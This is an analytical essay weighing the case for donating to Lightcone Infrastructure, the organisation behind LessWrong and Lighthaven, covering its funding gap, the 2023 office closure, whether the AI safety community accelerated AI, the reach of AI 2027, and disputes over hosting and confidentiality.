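Rose thinks this is quite plausible, because unpaid users write most of what makes the site valuable. He guesses that LessWrong's returns diminish three to ten times faster than those of many other organisations he funds, though he calls the number "very made-up". For example, if an extra $100,000 made the next dollar 5% less useful at one of those organisations, it would make it 15% to 50% less useful at LessWrong. He also sees reasons to be more hopeful, including staff who take large pay cuts and a team that thinks carefully about design.

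Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures team and gave $10,000, expects LessWrong to matter less in future because there are many other places to discuss advanced AI. He still considers Lightcone one of the best places to give. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave $3,000 in the 2024 appeal, when Lightcone needed about $3M to avoid serious cuts. He thought some other opportunities were probably better once Lightcone had raised that amount. Mowshowitz disagrees and believes Lightcone could make excellent use of more than ten times its annual $3M. He discloses that he is on the board of Lightcone's former parent organisation and has long known everyone involved.

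Lightcone needed to raise $1.4M for 2026 to avoid closing, and the last few dollars toward that total would have been worth far more than the average dollar. Donations between $1.4M and $2M would spare Lightcone a loan costing $100,000 to $120,000 a year in interest and lost rent, and would probably pay for another major project and one or two new staff. In June, the total on Lightcone's donation page was only about $57,000 above the $1.4M minimum. Unless much more had arrived by other routes, a few medium-sized gifts may have kept Lightcone open.

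Some donors would rather fund one kind of AI safety work than a general improvement to all of it. One donor gave an example with invented numbers, in which ten kinds of work each produce one unit of good and Lightcone makes each 20% better, adding two units in total. If a well-chosen policy group produces five, the donor should fund that group instead.

The arithmetic is fine, but the 20% is the total that Lightcone's existence adds, while the donor is choosing where to give next. Policy groups also use the forum and the campus. If policy work is one of the ten kinds and produces five units, Lightcone's contribution rises to 2.8, still well short of five. The comparison would change if the field grew a lot, because a 20% improvement is worth more when there is more work to improve.

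Donations also tell us little about what people think the next dollar will do for AI risk, because donors may reasonably be paying for something they use. Greenblatt described his gift as partly a matter of cooperation, since he had gained so much from the site. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*, the blogger Scott Alexander recommended Lightcone as a rare chance to support both an effective altruist charity and a pillar of the local community.

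### Could Lightcone do it for less?

One commenter calculated that Lightcone was spending $1.4M on six people, or about $230,000 each, and suggested halving their salaries while the organisation was struggling to survive. That would save $700,000, about a third of what Lightcone needed for 2026. Habryka's policy is to pay staff roughly 70% of what they could earn in industry, and he has let pay fall below that. Halving it would leave them with 35% or less of what they could earn elsewhere, and some would presumably leave.

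The same commenter thought Lighthaven should charge its regular clients close to the most they would pay. If Habryka's ratio is right, this would raise revenue by up to a third and more than close the campus's deficit. It would also cost the organisations Lighthaven is supposed to help about $1M a year, and many of them depend on donations themselves.

The forum's costs are harder to defend. Samin (2025) argued in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* that running and moderating a website shouldn't take hundreds of thousands of dollars, even if the site adds new features with its users' help. Habryka replied that nobody could run LessWrong for long for less than $200,000 a year, counting the income a volunteer would give up, and that even a skeleton crew would cost at least $300,000. The budget in his application on Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure* page included $1.3M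 for LessWrong's core staff and $0.1M for hosting and software. By his figures, about $1.1M a year was spent on more than the bare minimum.

He thinks LessWrong needs funding to survive. If development slowed sharply, he expects the site would die within three or four years, as the original did. In his replies to the 2024 appeal, he said the old LessWrong had moderators, working servers and people fixing bugs, but failed because nobody was developing it and it missed the move to mobile phones. That would be good evidence for paying developers, but in the Manifund application he also blamed a lack of moderators, and a skeleton crew could include moderators.

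Habryka's reply persuaded one researcher who had called LessWrong a clear success but doubted that more features would help. The researcher had asked whether donors could fund some of Lightcone's projects and not others. Habryka said they couldn't, because the same staff move between all of them. He also said that dismissing the specialist programmers and a third of the core team would have cut that year's $3M spending by only about 20%, since $2M of it was going to mortgage payments.

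## Whether a stronger community makes the world safer

Even cheap infrastructure is not worth funding if the people it helps do more harm than good. Suppose the AI safety community does 10 units of good through its research and 8 units of harm by speeding up AI development. Making everyone in it 20% more effective adds 0.4 units of net good. If the harm is really 12 units, the same improvement subtracts 0.4. Lightcone could avoid this by strengthening only the useful work, which would add 2 units in either case, but it would have to know which work is useful.

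Few critics have pressed this objection as hard as Lightcone's own leaders did in 2023.

### Why the offices closed

Lightcone rented the offices from WeWork. Habryka estimates that 500 to 600 people used them, including guests and partygoers. Rent was $70,000 a month, about 1.5 times what it needed to be, because Lightcone wanted to start within weeks and avoid a long lease. Food and drink cost another $35,000 a month. With contractors and staff time, the total came to about $1.4M a year.

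*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) contains the messages the two had sent to the people working there. Habryka wrote that the offices were valuable only if the existing community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, and he no longer trusted that it was. Money was not the main reason for the closure. The collapse of FTX greatly worsened doubts he already had. He thought FTX was an unusually large example of habits he saw throughout the community, including a somewhat deceptive relationship to the world.

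Lightcone had benefited from those habits too, because FTX funded it. Habryka wrote in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* that he thought it quite plausible that Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, had meant well. If he did, Lightcone should not rely heavily on people's good intentions when deciding whom to support.

Habryka's largest fear was that people worried about AI were speeding up its development. One of his examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that safety researchers helped develop. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Habryka guessed that the method had removed an obstacle to selling AI products, attracted a great deal of investment and perhaps set off an arms race between Microsoft and Google. He also thought that warnings about very powerful AI had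 mostly made people want to build it first. In his view, the community's ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he would have felt better about a world without any of those companies.

The offices had social problems as well. Several researchers told Habryka they thought more clearly away from Berkeley. He had also given in to pressure to keep out interesting but slightly awkward people, which he said was probably a terrible mistake. Pace had admitted many people because they were in good standing in effective altruism, even when he knew of no great work they had done. One newcomer, repeating a colleague's phrase, was looking for the next Yudkowsky or Christiano but knew little about Yudkowsky.

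Habryka suspected that some of his gloom came from watching his social circle become more professional, and that people in his position tend to invent fancy reasons for preferring how things used to be. That is a good reason to discount his complaints about the atmosphere, but it has less bearing on whether the community helped to start three AI companies. Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of three organisations based in the offices and 13 other people, and came away more hopeful about building something similar in future.

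### How much harm had the community done?

Habryka had written that a very substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate. In the replies to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, one commenter put the share at 10% to 20%. Rohin Shah agreed that a fair amount of DeepMind's safety work, especially his own, had this purpose. But he thought it was worth doing, and that Habryka was wrong to put all of DeepMind's work in that category. Another commenter suspected that the two sides were counting different people, since Habryka included Anthropic staff who build models and have little to do with safety research.

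What the persuasion achieves matters more than the percentage. Convincing the engineers at an AI company that their product could be dangerous may be one of the most useful things its safety team can do. But it becomes a problem if the company can then cite the team as proof that it takes safety seriously, and carry on as before.

Estimates of how much the community had sped up AI also differed widely. One commenter put it at about five years. Habryka, when asked, gave only about a 3% chance that it was more than a decade, because by then computing hardware would have become cheap enough for somebody else to try the same methods. Neither of them showed a calculation. Even a speed-up of two or three years could outweigh a lot of good research if people would have used the extra time to prepare.

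Some replies defended the community. A participant in the MATS training programme said they had learned alignment research more than three times as fast at the offices as when working apart from other researchers. Another commenter had lowered their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 80% to between 1% and 10%, and concluded that Habryka and Pace had done far more good than the two believed. A lower risk would make speeding up AI less harmful, but it wouldn't show that the community had reduced the risk.

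Closing the offices may not have changed much. One commenter understood that within a few weeks the organisations using them had raised money from the same funders for a new office. If that is right, Lightcone stopped contributing to a community it distrusted but did little to slow that community down. The offices would also have done less good, and less harm, than their size suggested.

In 2025 a reader asked how Lightcone could prioritize Lighthaven after saying its offices might be harmful. Habryka replied that Lighthaven charges for most things, which discourages flattery, and that it attracts more people from outside the community. Lighthaven has 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's staff, while more than 100 people could use the old offices more or less permanently. He felt good about supporting all of Lighthaven's residents, but said that giving everyone from the old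 offices the same help would probably do more harm than good.

This answers Pace's complaint about who got in. It does less to address the fear of speeding up AI, because careful selection would not have prevented the harm Habryka attributed to human-feedback training. The researchers who developed that method were capable and well-meaning, and Lightcone would gladly have given them office space.

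### Influence on the AI companies

Habryka counts LessWrong's influence on the leaders of the biggest AI companies as a success. He means OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI, and he gives his evidence in a footnote to Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising post. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early LessWrong poster and credits Yudkowsky with his decision to work on general AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, attended a Center for Applied Rationality workshop in 2015. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, was strongly influenced by Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which owed a lot to LessWrong. Much of Anthropic's leadership reads the site or writes on it.

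In 2023 Habryka had cited much the same history as a reason to fear that the community was doing harm. Legg is the clearest case, because a writer now known for warning against superhuman AI helped persuade him to build it. Leaders who have read the warnings may still be more careful than whoever would otherwise have run these companies. Whether the influence was good depends on that comparison, which Habryka doesn't make.

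Lightcone also deserves little of the credit or blame for most of this. Legg helped found DeepMind in 2010 and Sutskever went to his workshop in 2015, both before Habryka rebuilt LessWrong. Of the companies, the new site could have had the most effect on Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

In 2023, Habryka was not reassured by Anthropic, whose plan he described as doing a lot of work on more capable AI to get a seat at the table later, and then being more careful than everyone else. The plan depended on trusting the company's leaders, and he said he could only marginally tell their moral character apart from that of FTX's leaders. Lightcone Commons now hopes to help Anthropic's employees donate their money.

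Habryka wants to cap the share of Lightcone's own funding that comes from AI companies or their current employees, tentatively at 40%. He expects people who work together to hold similar views, and fears they could jointly withdraw their support if Lightcone disagreed with them. A commenter argued that twenty employees with varied opinions would be safer funders than one big foundation. Habryka agreed, but he already regretted having relied so much on Open Philanthropy.

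### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the best test of how widely Lightcone can spread a message. The scenario describes AI systems that take over AI research and soon far exceed human ability. Humanity loses control in one ending and slows down in time in another. Habryka counts more than 9 million views and about 100 million people who have read or watched something about it. He also says the US vice president read it.

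The *AI 2027* site's roughly 5 million visitors spent 745,423 hours on it in 2025, or about nine minutes each, so many of them can't have read the whole scenario. The total is still more than the 578,733 hours people spent on everything that the careers adviser 80,000 Hours counted in its latest report. 80,000 Hours spends about $15M a year, so Habryka argues that *AI 2027*, which cost about $750,000, would have been worth funding at $15M.

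Habryka and the AI Futures team disagree about how much of this was Lightcone's doing. Habryka claims 30% of the credit for the design and branding, while the team's estimates put Lightcone's share closer to 15%. On the $15M valuation, Lightcone's contribution was worth $4.5M by his figure and $2.25M by theirs. The lower figure would still cover the roughly $2M Lightcone needed for 2026, but only if an hour spent on *AI 2027* does as much good as an hour spent on careers advice.

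Habryka guesses that the attention *AI 2027* received was good for the world, though he says this is "certainly not obvious". In December 2025 he wrote that the scenario's timelines were too short. He also found its happier ending extremely unrealistic, because humanity suddenly gets a superintelligence that does what people want. He thought some of the forecasting models had become too complicated for even their authors to understand. He defends the scenario because he thinks vague warnings teach people little, and he expects reality to look more like *AI 2027* than like any other story of the future he has seen.

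His colleague Raymond Arnold is not sure whether *AI 2027* did more good than harm. He was more confident about the sequel that Lightcone planned to work on with the AI Futures team in 2026, provided it found an audience. Arnold's uncertainty about *AI 2027* is reasonable, because the story shows American and Chinese developers racing each other, and an official could finish it wanting to slow AI down or wanting to make sure their own country wins. Habryka complained in 2023 that warnings had mostly had the second effect.

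Good design makes this harder to judge. One commenter compared Lightcone's websites to printing a report as a glossy brochure, and wondered whether the dashboard beside the text of *AI 2027* helped people think or mainly made them trust it. Another replied that most people, including powerful ones, get their opinions from television, short videos and conversation, so anything that gets them to read a long argument is an improvement. Both can be right, since good design attracts readers to good and bad arguments alike. That matters when the designer seriously doubts the content.

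Habryka had fewer reservations about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes more of the points he cares about. It became a New York Times bestseller, and he gives Lightcone about 7% of the credit for its impact. He claims about 35% of the credit for *Deciding to Win*, because he thinks it would otherwise have been a PDF that was hard to read on a phone. Its connection to AI risk is the most indirect. The Democrats would have to take the advice, win elections with it and govern better as a result, and that would have to lead to better decisions about AI.

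### Too few people worth helping

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who once ran an introductory course on AI safety, gave Lightcone $100,000 in its 2024 appeal and nothing the following year. He thought its staff multiplied other people's efforts "to a pretty insane degree", but he wanted very few people's efforts multiplied. He would have preferred one or two staff to keep LessWrong running while the others left to do research or build something new. *Deciding to Win* thanked many people on its website without mentioning Lightcone, which he saw as a warning sign. He thought that helping allies who wouldn't acknowledge the help could easily backfire.

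Arnold replied that he was prioritizing the *AI 2027* sequel and similar work to get people to see that AI can't be handled as "politics-as-usual". He believed 2025 and 2026 were a brief period in which such work could have a lot of influence, and expected to return afterwards to alignment research that is harder to explain to outsiders.

Ngo thought that AI companies would draw the world's attention to AI without the community's help, and that the community had little that was reliably good to direct people towards once they were paying attention. Arnold saw a contradiction, because the companies would hardly direct that attention anywhere useful. Ngo conceded the point and argued instead that new AI products get everyone's attention, but the companies struggle to control what people conclude from them, which leaves room for someone with a better account. On this view, Lightcone should work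 out what it would say if the whole world were listening, and worry less about getting the world to listen.

The revised argument applies better to *AI 2027* than to the MIRI book, whose title at least implies a policy. But governments need a policy detailed enough to carry out, and a website can't supply those details if nobody has worked them out. Arnold's best answer is that if the important decisions come soon, an audience that already understands the problem may be worth having before the plan is finished. Waiting makes more sense if, as Ngo suspects, people who still need to be alerted to the problem won't do much careful thinking about it anyway.

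Daniel Kokotajlo raised a different danger in the 2024 appeal, before he published *AI 2027*. He thought humanity's prospects might depend mostly on whether the US president and other powerful people take the risk seriously when very powerful AI is close. In his view, they might listen if they associate the idea with respected professors such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but not if they associate it with "nerdy weirdos" from LessWrong, in which case it might have been better if the site had never existed.

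He donated anyway. He argued that nobody can be sure how such effects will turn out, and that Lightcone's standards of honesty and careful reasoning were perhaps the highest in the field. He expected any harm it did to come from indirect effects like this one, not from bad behaviour. Good conduct doesn't solve the problem he described, because honest people can still fail to persuade others. The reception of his own scenario is more reassuring, since it reached the vice president despite its links to the community.

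### Whom to let in

A group that warns about AI risk is judged partly by the people it associates with. In June 2024 *The Guardian* reported that several events at Lighthaven had given a platform to prominent people whom the newspaper linked to scientific racism. Outside organisations run almost all of the campus's events, so a speaker's presence doesn't mean that Lightcone agrees with them. But a politician who reads the story is unlikely to make that distinction, and Lightcone does decide who can rent the venue.

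Samin objected to Lighthaven hosting an event with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Habryka had also said that AI companies could hold events there to recruit staff who would make their systems more capable, perhaps at a higher price. Some of Samin's friends regretted their donations when they heard this. They had given money to a place that advertises itself as improving humanity's long-term trajectory, and did not want it to help companies they believed were endangering everyone.

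Habryka confirmed the policy but said that the surcharge was the whole point. He might charge three or four times the usual price, possibly enough to pay for months of Lightcone's work, and thought that at some price the deal would cost a company more than it gained. A commenter pointed out that a company would only agree if it expected to benefit. Even if the company does benefit, the deal makes sense for Lightcone if the money reduces risk more than the extra recruits increase it. That is very hard to estimate, and an organisation short of money will be tempted to estimate in the deal's favour.

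Altman's talk is easier to defend than a recruiting event, which simply provides a service. People who disagree with a speaker can challenge him, as they can reply to a post on LessWrong. Simon Lermen, a safety researcher and Lightcone donor, was pleased by the talk because he thought the safety community might be able to influence Altman a little.

Habryka's experience also shows how too much concern for a community's reputation can lead people to try to suppress posts. By 2022 several influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts or threaten their authors with moderation. The subjects included OpenAI's apparent lack of interest in alignment and the use of genetically altered mosquitoes against malaria. None of these people had first posted a reply arguing against what they wanted removed. A forum that gave in to such requests would be less embarrassing, but its readers could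 no longer assume they were seeing the best objections.

Openness also requires people to trust whoever runs the place, which is the subject of Samin's other complaint. He says he told Habryka about the plans of a third party with similar goals, hoping the two would cooperate, and afterwards asked Habryka to use the information only for that purpose. According to *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, the revised version of Samin's post, Habryka took a week to reply and then refused. Samin concluded that Habryka was willing to use the information against the third party, whom he disliked. As far as Samin knew, Habryka had not had an opportunity to do so.

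Habryka says that many of Samin's claims are false. He says Samin wanted a promise far stronger than confidentiality, one that would have barred Habryka from even considering the information in his own plans if doing so might hurt the third party. Habryka says he would have refused that condition if asked in advance, and that he has treated the information as sensitive. Pace confirmed that Habryka keeps many secrets, including some from Pace. Another user, Vaniver, thought that such promises must be agreed beforehand and should be rare.

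Samin's late request was unreasonable if it was as broad as Habryka says, which Samin disputes. Either way, people who deal with Habryka now know to agree on terms before they tell him anything sensitive. This matters more for Habryka than for most people because he is one of the evaluators to whom Lightcone Commons applicants describe their plans. Samin also asked for a promise that staff would not read users' private messages. Habryka said staff read them only when a participant reports a conversation as spam, though error logs sometimes capture message contents and LessWrong has no special safeguard against this.

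Samin has since added that Lightcone banned him from Lighthaven and put him on a list it shares with event organisers, while a well-known online campaigner for faster AI development can still attend.
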